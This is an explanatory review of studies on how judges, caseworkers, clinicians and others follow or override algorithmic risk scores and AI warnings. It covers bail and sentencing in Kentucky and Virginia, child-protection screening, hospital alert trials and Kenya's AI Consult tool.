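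Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* reports that judges in Kentucky became more lenient but then drifted back to their old habits, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose along with releases. Advocates of risk scores had hoped for more releases without these increases, which did not happen in Kentucky. The rise in crime does not prove that the extra releases were mistakes, since the legislature wanted fewer people in jail and releasing more people is likely to do some harm.

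The evidence on race in Kentucky is mixed. Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in pretrial detention after allowing for regional differences in trends. But The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 study in which judges overrode moderate-risk scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson told the outlet that judges took "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants. Both findings can be right, because the first is about detention overall and the second is about cash bail for defendants labeled moderate risk. A statewide average can hide unequal treatment within that group, where the label is most ambiguous.

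### When the judge has another aim

A bail judge who ignores a good prediction is probably making a mistake, but a sentencing judge may not be, because a sentence is also supposed to reflect how blameworthy the offender is. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that they could divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion.

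The scores still affected sentences. Offenders who narrowly qualified for a diversion recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But while low-risk offenders received more lenient sentences, high-risk offenders received longer ones, so the overall incarceration rate did not change. There was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

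Age explains much of this. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older ones. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of these overrides were errors if the only goal was to predict crime, but a judge can understand the risk and still think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

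Overrides for Black defendants are harder to defend. An online appendix by Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compares people with the same risk score and recommended sentence. Black defendants' sentences were about 12% longer after further adjustments, including for the judge and for an alternative risk score that took race into account. Judges used the same discretion to show leniency to young defendants, whose sentences were about 23% shorter. Introducing risk scores did not measurably widen the racial gap statewide, but the gap did widen in the courts that responded most to the scores. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* reports a similar pattern in more than 50,000 Virginia convictions. It found much less jail time for low-risk offenders and apparent discrimination against Black offenders.

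The tool also predicted reoffending only slightly better than chance. Given one person who reoffended and one who did not, Virginia's score ranks the reoffender as riskier 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac built a more sophisticated model with more data and reached only 59%. Judges who lost interest in the score may have judged its value about right.

Across the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find that risk scores have at most modest effects, and they find no sign that judges over-rely on them. The doctors and students, by contrast, followed planted errors. But the judges in the mid-Atlantic city mostly replaced the algorithm's mistakes with a larger number of their own.

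### Caseworkers who knew what the score left out

The evidence from child protection is more encouraging. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives about 15,000 calls a year about possible abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Call screeners decide which calls to investigate, and they see a model's score for how likely an investigation is to end with the child's removal from home.

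For a time, a fault made a child welfare screening system miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault as a natural experiment. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Because the fault was in the calculation, the comparison didn't depend on knowing what would have happened to each child.

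*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that the screeners could open the county's records and see the family's real history. The doctors in the heart-sound experiment had no comparable information. A screener who saw a low score next to a long list of earlier reports had good reason to doubt it. The study shows that people can catch a score built on wrong data when they can see the right data, but not that they can tell when a correctly calculated score will predict badly. That task is harder, and most of the bail judges failed at it.

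*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether showing social workers a risk score improves children's lives. In a large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reported families to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, a computer randomly determined for each household whether the team could see a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the child would go into foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams didn't have to look at the score, but they recorded it in their notes in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

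The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the teams decided to investigate their families. Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by about 60%, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

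The teams achieved this by shifting investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, not by obeying the score. They investigated about as many families as before, and did not investigate more of the children with high scores. The score summarised the family's past contact with the authorities, nearly all of which the workers could have looked up themselves. The workers knew that it took no account of the new allegation. Their training included the example of a child with no history, and therefore a low score, whose case the law still required them to investigate because there was a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

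Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers the effort of piecing together the family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. The teams' notes support this: when teams had the score, they talked more about family structure and about current circumstances in light of the past. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases and in cases where workers had expressed uncertainty.

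Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even at the same level of risk. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, with no detectable increase in harm. Only about 4% of the children in the trial were Black, so this result needs repeating. Gaps in harm by ethnicity, sex and income also roughly halved, but those changes were not statistically significant.

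Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. They based this estimate on modelling rather than on the randomised comparison, because the algorithm did not decide investigations for any group of families, which would have been illegal and impractical.

Both the caseworkers and the bail judges knew things the algorithm didn't, so that alone doesn't explain why the caseworkers succeeded. One difference is that the caseworkers' most important extra fact, the allegation itself, was plainly relevant and plainly missing from the score, while the judges had to pick useful details out of a report full of distracting ones. Each team of caseworkers also discussed a case until everyone agreed, whereas a judge could override the algorithm alone in a few minutes. The Colorado trial did not compare group discussion with individual decisions,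 so we can only guess how much the discussion contributed.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

People can introduce bias by following advice selectively, even when the advice is neutral. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) use the term "selective adherence" for one form of this, following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person concerned. They tested for it in the Netherlands with invented personnel decisions, and also tested whether people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert who gave the same advice.

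People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of their three experiments. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more likely to accept advice that fitted a group stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. An official who behaved this way could use an even-handed system and still make unequal decisions, by accepting its warnings about one group and dismissing the same warnings about another. The 2019 study found a similar pattern among Kentucky's judges.

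The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. This may be because civil servants are more careful than the public, or because the experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them unusually alert to both algorithms and prejudice. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk-scoring system.

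### Knowledge of AI and seconds per target

In military decisions, outcomes can be even harder to check, and public evidence is scarce. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice from either an AI or a human. People who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a brief introduction to AI could make them more deferential than no introduction. But the participants were members of the public with no lives at stake, and the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge, so the results don't establish what training would do.

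The best-known account of real targeting is an April 2024 investigation of Israel's war in Gaza by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and its partner *Local Call*, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their military ranks.

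The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and described the software as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. It also said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. There are no public records of review times or overrides that would let outsiders settle the dispute.

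If the officers' description is accurate, a person approved every strike but could catch only one kind of error. Checking the target's sex would reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but not that it had marked a male civilian who shared a militant's name or had a militant's old phone. More time would not have helped much unless the officer had other evidence, as the screeners in Allegheny County did.

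## Why do correct warnings often fail to change outcomes?

An AI can also be right and make no difference, as happened with the haemorrhage software at the Swedish hospital. A warning helps a patient only if every later step succeeds, so the share of harm that a warning system can avert is at most a product:

share of harm averted ≤ detected × noticed in time × believed × acted on × helped by the action

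Each factor is the share of cases that get through a step, out of those that got through all the earlier ones. The product is an upper limit on the share of harm the system averts, because false alarms also do harm, such as needless treatment and time taken from other patients. Even if 80% of the cases reaching each of the five steps get through it, the system averts at most 33% of the harm.

### An accurate model and no fewer blood clots

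*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital. Every day, a model used each child's medical record to estimate their risk of a blood clot. In a random half of 17,427 hospital stays, a haematologist (a specialist in blood disorders) read the record if the estimated risk was 2.5% or more. If the child had no reason to avoid blood thinners, the haematologist recommended them to the treating team in person or by phone, and the team decided whether to give them. In the other half, nobody acted on the estimates.

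The model flagged 121 of the 135 children who developed clots, or 90%. But teams followed only 25.8% of the recommendations to start blood thinners. Clots developed in 77 of 8,717 hospital stays with the model's help and 58 of 8,710 without it. The difference of 2.2 per 1,000 stays (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 4.8) was not statistically significant.

Multiplying 0.90 by 0.26 gives 23%, the share of clots that the warnings could have prevented if the treatment always worked. This assumes that teams accept the advice as often for children who would develop a clot without treatment as for other children. The calculation also excludes two steps at which children dropped out before any recommendation.

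| Step | Hospital stays | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The model flags the child | 974 | – |
| A haematologist reviews the record | 490 | 50% |
| The haematologist recommends blood thinners | 287 | 59% |
| The team starts them | 74 | 26% |

Half of the flagged children had no review because the haematologists did not work on the trial at weekends or on holidays. Others were very premature, about to have major surgery or at risk of bleeding. Only 7.6% of flagged children got the recommended treatment, which lowers the ceiling from 23% to about 7%. Treatment was similarly rare among the children who developed clots. In a commentary for The Hospitalist, the physician F. Perry Wilson counts 77 of them in the intervention group. The model flagged 71, haematologists recommended treatment for 16, and teams treated seven.

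The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in clots of about 40%. Even if the drugs worked perfectly, the largest possible fall was about 7%, which the trial would almost certainly have missed. A model that flagged every child who later had a clot would have raised that maximum only from 6.8% to 7.6%, while reviewing every flagged child, including at weekends, would have raised it to about 14%.

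### Were the doctors wrong to refuse?

Walker and colleagues think the low acceptance of their advice was the main reason for the result. Doctors feared that blood thinners would cause a major bleed, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and none of the 74 treated children had one. But in a group that small, seeing no major bleeds is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, not far below the 5.4% of flagged children in the control group who developed a clot.

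The doctors also had reason to doubt that the drugs would work. *Prevention of Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism in Children* (Faustino and Raffini, 2017) notes that randomised trials in children had failed to show that preventive drugs stop clots caused by central venous catheters, the most important risk factor. If the last factor in the product, the chance that the treatment works, is close to zero, improving the others achieves little. In the Vanderbilt trial, 9.5% of the children whose teams followed the advice developed a clot, compared with 4.2% of those whose teams declined it. The treated children already had higher predicted risks, and after adjustment neither group differed clearly from the control group.

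So the model could predict a child's risk correctly and still lead to a recommendation of doubtful value. Vanderbilt's next trial avoids some of these problems. Walsh, Long and colleagues (2025) plan to test an alert in the records of hospitalised adults, for whom there is much better evidence that preventive drugs work (*AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support to Reduce Hospital-Acquired Venous Thromboembolism*). The alert is for high-risk patients who are not already receiving prevention and have no known reason to avoid it.

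### Does it help to require a response?

Many warnings go unheeded, so requiring staff to respond seems an obvious remedy. Five studies of hospital warning systems allow a rough test of this, because what staff were required to do varied across the studies.

*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) tested the least demanding warning, a screen showing patients' changing risk on a heart ward in Virginia. Staff were trained but did not have to act when a patient's risk rose.

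At the University of Chicago, a model's risk score led to a visit from a kidney specialist (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, 2026, *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*). The specialist had to speak to the patient's team within six hours and leave written advice, which the team was free to ignore.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the use of software in Taiwan to predict patients' risk of death from electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Physicians received a report and a warning message when a patient's predicted risk was higher than that of 95% of people.

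Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the CONCERN system on 74 units in four American hospitals (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). CONCERN looks for signs that nurses are worried, such as extra checks and notes, and shows a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name. The researchers left the hospitals' rules for responding to a deteriorating patient unchanged.

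The fifth study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), examined a risk score made by Epic, a supplier of electronic medical records. Scores above a threshold triggered an alert and a joint procedure for nurses and physicians. Instead of randomising patients, the researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a threshold with those just below it, on the assumption that the two groups are otherwise alike.

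| Warning | Patients or stays | What it asked of staff | Main result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk display, Virginia | 10,422 | Nothing specific | No change in hours free of deterioration |
| Kidney consultation, Chicago | 180 | A specialist's visit, with optional advice | Peak rise in creatinine 0.08 mg/dL greater (about −0.06 to 0.22) |
| Heart-tracing alert, Taiwan | 15,965 | To read a report and warning message | Hazard ratio for death 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
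| CONCERN | 60,893 | Nothing new | Hazard ratio for death 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Epic score | 963 near the threshold | A joint nurse–physician procedure | Escalations of care 10.4 points lower (0.8 to 20.1) |

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. A hazard ratio below 1 means that patients in the group with the warning died at a lower rate.

Whether staff had to respond to a warning does not explain this set of results. The Virginia and Epic results fit that explanation, but CONCERN was as passive as the Virginia display and had the largest reported effect on deaths. In the Chicago trial, a specialist went to the bedside, and there was still no benefit. A required response may still help, because no study randomly assigned staff to a required or an optional response, and the systems differed in many other ways.

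Rossetti and colleagues' analysis of CONCERN stopped at each patient's first bad event, so it did not count the death of a patient who made an unplanned move to intensive care and then died there. Unplanned moves to intensive care were 25% more common with CONCERN (hazard ratio 1.25, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.43). The warnings may have saved lives by getting patients there sooner, but the counting rule could also account for part of the fall in deaths.

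The Epic study counted moves to intensive care as a bad outcome, along with emergency team calls and cardiac arrests, but in another study such moves may have been one way the warnings helped patients. In Taiwan, too, high-risk patients received more intensive care when their physicians got the alert, and the fall in deaths was concentrated among them (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.90). Lin and colleagues, several of whom may profit from the software, say they do not fully know how the alert reduced deaths.

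A better explanation for the mixed results may be that only some warnings gave staff new information that they could act on. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes CONCERN as making nurses' instincts visible to the whole care team, which can then turn to intensive care if a patient is getting worse. In MARS-ED, an emergency department trial, the risk score was accurate but gave doctors little new information, because their own intuition was nearly as good. The score changed the treatment plan of one patient in 644, according to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026).

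The Chicago consultations had a different weakness, which was that teams often did not fully follow the advice. ACDIS's *AI-triggered nephrology consult fails to prevent acute kidney injury in trial* reports that teams fully followed 41% of the specialists' advice on drugs and fluids, compared with 68% when a patient in the usual-care group had a consultation. Teams had requested the usual-care consultations, while the early ones were unrequested and took place before blood tests showed any kidney injury. Of the recommendations from the early consultations, 29% concerned the patient's diet.

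Comparing patients whose staff responded to an alert with those whose staff did not is a misleading test of whether responding helps. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* made this comparison among 2,906 patients who triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of them within 24 hours, and 1.06% of this group had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the rest. But a patient whose heart stopped before staff responded could only be counted in the second group. Staff may also have responded more often to the patients they thought they could help.

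### Why most alarms are false

Doctors who ignore warnings may have learned to do so from experience. Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. Suppose a system flags 90% of patients who have a condition and correctly passes 90% of those who don't. The share of its alerts that are true depends on how common the condition is:

| Patients with the condition | True alerts per 10,000 patients | False alerts per 10,000 patients | Share of alerts that are true |
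|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

When 1% of patients have the condition, 100 in 10,000 have it, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 10% of the 9,900 who don't have it, which makes 990 false alarms, or 11 for every true one. For half of the alerts to be true, the system would have to flag fewer than 1% of the patients without the condition.

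The Vanderbilt model had almost exactly this accuracy. In the control group, where the haematologists did not intervene, it flagged 932 hospital stays, and the child developed a clot in 50 of them. In the other group, teams declined the recommended treatment in 213 cases, and no clot followed in 204 of them. A doctor who refused would nearly always have seen the child avoid a clot, which would make the next refusal easier.

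An alarm that is usually false can still be very informative. Flagged children in the control group were about 50 times as likely to develop a clot as unflagged ones. A 5% risk is a good reason to look at a child more closely or remove a catheter sooner, because these have few downsides, but it is a weaker reason to give a drug that can cause bleeding.

### Overrides and alert fatigue

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. But an override rate, like an agreement rate, doesn't show on its own whether the decisions were right. If 92% of a system's alerts are false, a doctor who overrides 92% of them could be making no mistakes.

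Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond less to warnings because there are so many of them or because so many are false. Making a warning system more sensitive can therefore reduce how often people act on it. Suppose a hospital adjusts its system to detect 95% of cases instead of 90%, and the extra alarms reduce the share of detected cases that staff act on from 50% to 40%. The share of all cases that staff act on then falls from 45% to 38%, so the more sensitive system helps fewer patients.

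One response is to let doctors screen the alerts. *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?* (Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues, 2026) studied hospital doctors who received alerts about patients at high risk of dying. When the doctors agreed with an alert, they were much more likely to refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation plan, but their judgement did not make the predictions meaningfully more accurate. The doctors' screening worked about as well as sending alerts only for patients with a predicted risk of at least 50%, although it identified more of the patients who later died.

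### Warnings for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, has tried to limit false and useless alarms. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses the language model GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes for possible errors during the visit. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can then continue without changing anything.

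*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda revised an AI tool that had given clinicians advice only when they asked for it. Clinicians used the earlier version in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice. In testing, red alerts appeared too often for missing details of a patient's history, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. Acknowledging one alert could also set off another before the clinician had finished typing. If advice arrived only when the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had usually explained the treatment already and found it awkward to take it back.

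Korom and colleagues then studied 39,849 visits. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest to show which alerts they would have received. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems unresolved almost as often as those who didn't, in 35–40% of visits. Penda then sped up the software, appointed experienced colleagues as coaches, and told clinicians how their response rates compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

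| Reduction in errors with the tool | First month | After coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. The improvement coincided with the coaching, but by then clinicians also had more practice and faster software. Independent physicians judged the errors from the written notes without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Since the tool also prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the gain may reflect better records rather than better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

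Patients whose clinician had the tool did not clearly do better. When called eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients (p = 0.23). Only about 40% of patients answered the call.

The study also recorded two deaths that might have been prevented if the clinician had seen the software's warnings and acted on them. A young adult with chest pain saw a clinician without the tool, and the software logged several red alerts, not shown to the clinician, recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen saw a clinician who had the tool. It produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

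*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, the randomised trial in Kenya that found no significant difference in treatment failure, tested nearly the same tool in the same network. This time, Penda added no incentives to follow the advice. A panel of Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 91.8% of the advice to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' decision justified in only 28.4% of cases.

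Errors in the advice can't explain why clinicians so often departed from it, but correct advice isn't always useful. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026) that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time, although they were seldom wrong. On one visit, a yellow alert about a baby's fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest and find a heart defect. She would otherwise have diagnosed a cold and sent him home. A clinician who stops reading alerts because many are unhelpful will miss ones like that.

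Even perfect compliance might not have produced a visible benefit, because treatment so rarely failed. Suppose errors cause half of all treatment failures and the tool prevents 15% of those errors. Failures would fall from 2.0% of patients to 1.85%. The trial was only large enough to reliably detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of its researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

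### Nobody to answer the alarm

Many warnings fail for reasons that have little to do with people's opinions of the AI. The simplest is that nobody has the job of responding. At Vanderbilt, half the warnings failed for this reason alone, because the model ran every day but the haematologists worked only on weekdays. Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, assigns the job in advance. Every day, a team of intensive care physicians visits the 15 patients with the highest risk scores, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*.

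Choosing a fixed number of patients also keeps the number of alerts within what the team can handle, but the sixteenth patient gets no visit, however ill. A risk threshold doesn't cap the number of alerts. In Chicago, researchers found 3,929 patients with raised scores over about three years of recruitment, or between three and four a day. *10 tips on how to use dynamic risk assessment and alerts* notes that kidney specialists are scarce in many places. Responding takes time even without a specialist. In Korom and colleagues' study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. A clinician who spent that much longer on every patient would see about a fifth fewer in a day. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups.

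Sometimes staff have no remedy to offer. Penda had to stop its tool from recommending tests that its clinics didn't have. The specialists in Churpek and colleagues' study often advised stopping or reducing a drug that might harm the kidneys, but nobody knows whether doing so helps before blood tests show an injury. An alert is more useful if it comes with something to do. *10 tips* describes a before-and-after study in which a kidney alert came with a link to a set of standard measures, and deaths among patients who developed kidney injury fell from 27% to 22%.

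Finally, the person who receives the warning may lack the authority to act on it. The specialists at Vanderbilt and Chicago could only advise, and at Vanderbilt another consultant sometimes turned the advice down. A hospital can give someone else that authority without letting the software order treatment. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) describes a British hospital that sent abnormal vital signs straight to a rapid response team, whose job is to treat patients in danger. The system relied on ordinary measurements rather than sophisticated predictions. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%), though this was also a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

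## Does a person with an AI decide better than either alone?

A doctor may make fewer mistakes with software than without it, but still more than the software would make alone. Researchers call any improvement over the person alone "human augmentation". They use "synergy" only when the person and the AI together also do better than the AI alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each effect as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. On average, combinations did much better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

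| Effect sizes | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks of choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks of creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creative tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference from decision tasks was significant.

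In one of the experiments, people with an AI did better than either alone on one task but worse than the AI alone on another, though the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same. In judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. A rough calculation supports this. If the people and the AI made their mistakes independently, at least one of them was right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. People with the AI scored about 19 points below that limit on the reviews and 5 points below it on the birds.

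The pattern also has a simpler explanation. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Where people were better than the AI, any improvement on their own performance counted as synergy. Where the AI was better, people improved even more (g = 0.74), but this counted as synergy only if they outperformed the AI.

The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI in them was far weaker than today's. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, and in these experiments, when the AI was better than the person, the two together tended to do worse than the AI alone. The average loss of 0.23 still can't be assumed to apply to any particular system now, because results varied enormously between experiments and Vaccaro and colleagues could explain only part of the variation.

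### Did people have a chance to learn?

Vaccaro and colleagues found that explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference. In a reanalysis, Berger, Burton and colleagues reply that most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn when the AI was right (*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, 2026, first posted in December 2025). A typical experiment lasted one session, had about 30 cases and no practice, and never told people the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any such feedback.

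A person and an AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone when the person received both explanations and feedback (g = 0.30, 95% credible interval −0.18 to 0.48), but did worse when the person received explanations without feedback (g = −0.31, −0.48 to −0.11). Feedback made no detectable difference when there were no explanations.

The idea is plausible because explanations are more useful to people who have learned to recognise the AI's bad ones. Shaw and Nave's participants also caught more of a chatbot's errors when they received feedback and payment. But the favourable estimate rests on 24 effect sizes from at most ten papers, and its interval includes zero. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so the papers that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. Berger and colleagues got similar results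 when they adjusted for the factors in the original analysis, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. They describe their evidence as tentative.

If they are right, the benefit will still be hard to get in many workplaces. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether a scan showed cancer, and a judge never learns what a detained defendant would have done.

### Counting the same evidence twice

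People may be bad at combining an AI's advice with their own judgement, even when they know how reliable the AI is. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Judged against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists, the AI, which dates from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

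Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. It improved their accuracy when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI's prediction was uncertain. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did make the radiologists more accurate on average.

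Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. That wastes good advice, but it can't by itself explain why advice made them less accurate. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had examined.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI reacts to the same shadow, and its prediction would triple the odds if it were independent evidence, raising the radiologist's estimate to 43%, or odds of 3 to 4. But if the AI has detected nothing the radiologist missed, the estimate should stay at 20%. A radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of the proper weight, roughly what Agarwal and colleagues estimated, arrives at about 25%. In this case, giving the AI too little weight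 reduces the error from counting the shadow twice. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help with some X-rays and do harm with others.

Seeing a doctor's answer can also influence an AI's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a language model gave either a first or a second opinion, and the researchers later examined 29 cases of each kind. The model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the model had.

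A physician may therefore take the model's agreement as independent confirmation when the model is only repeating the physician's own view. Nearly all the physicians in both groups said the model's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. The trial doesn't settle which order is better overall, because it was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points and the difference it found was three. It also tested a version of GPT-4 in December 2024 and January 2025, and a newer model might be less easily influenced.

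### Splitting the cases

If people are bad at combining an AI's advice with their own judgment, a hospital could instead give each case to either the AI or the person. In an invented example, the AI is slightly better at easy cases and the person is much better at hard ones.

| Cases | Share | AI accuracy | Person's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 99% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 70% | 85% |
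| All | 100% | 93.2% | 93.0% |

Giving the easy cases to the AI and the hard ones to the person produces an accuracy of:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.962, or 96.2%

Out of 1,000 cases, the AI alone would get 68 wrong and the person alone would get 70 wrong. With the cases split between them, they would get 38 wrong, and the person would have only 200 cases to handle.

In principle, having the AI and the person both judge every case could do better still. If they made their mistakes independently, at least one would be right in 99.1% of cases, but the person would have to recognise which one each time. As noted earlier, successful corrections must outnumber new mistakes. The AI gets only eight of the 800 easy cases wrong, so a reviewer who caught all eight would still do more harm than good by overriding more than eight of its 792 right answers, or just over 1%. Splitting the cases leaves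 those eight errors uncorrected but protects the 792 right answers.

To split cases this way, the hospital must know how accurate the AI and the person are on each kind of case, and be able to tell which kind a new case is before anyone knows the answer. The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. Accuracy is still 95.0% if the hospital mistakes a fifth of the easy cases for hard ones and a fifth of the hard cases for easy ones.

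That figure assumes the AI is right on 70% of the hard cases it keeps by mistake. But hard cases that look easy may be the kind the AI gets wrong. If it were right on only 30% of them, overall accuracy would be 93.4%, hardly better than the AI alone.

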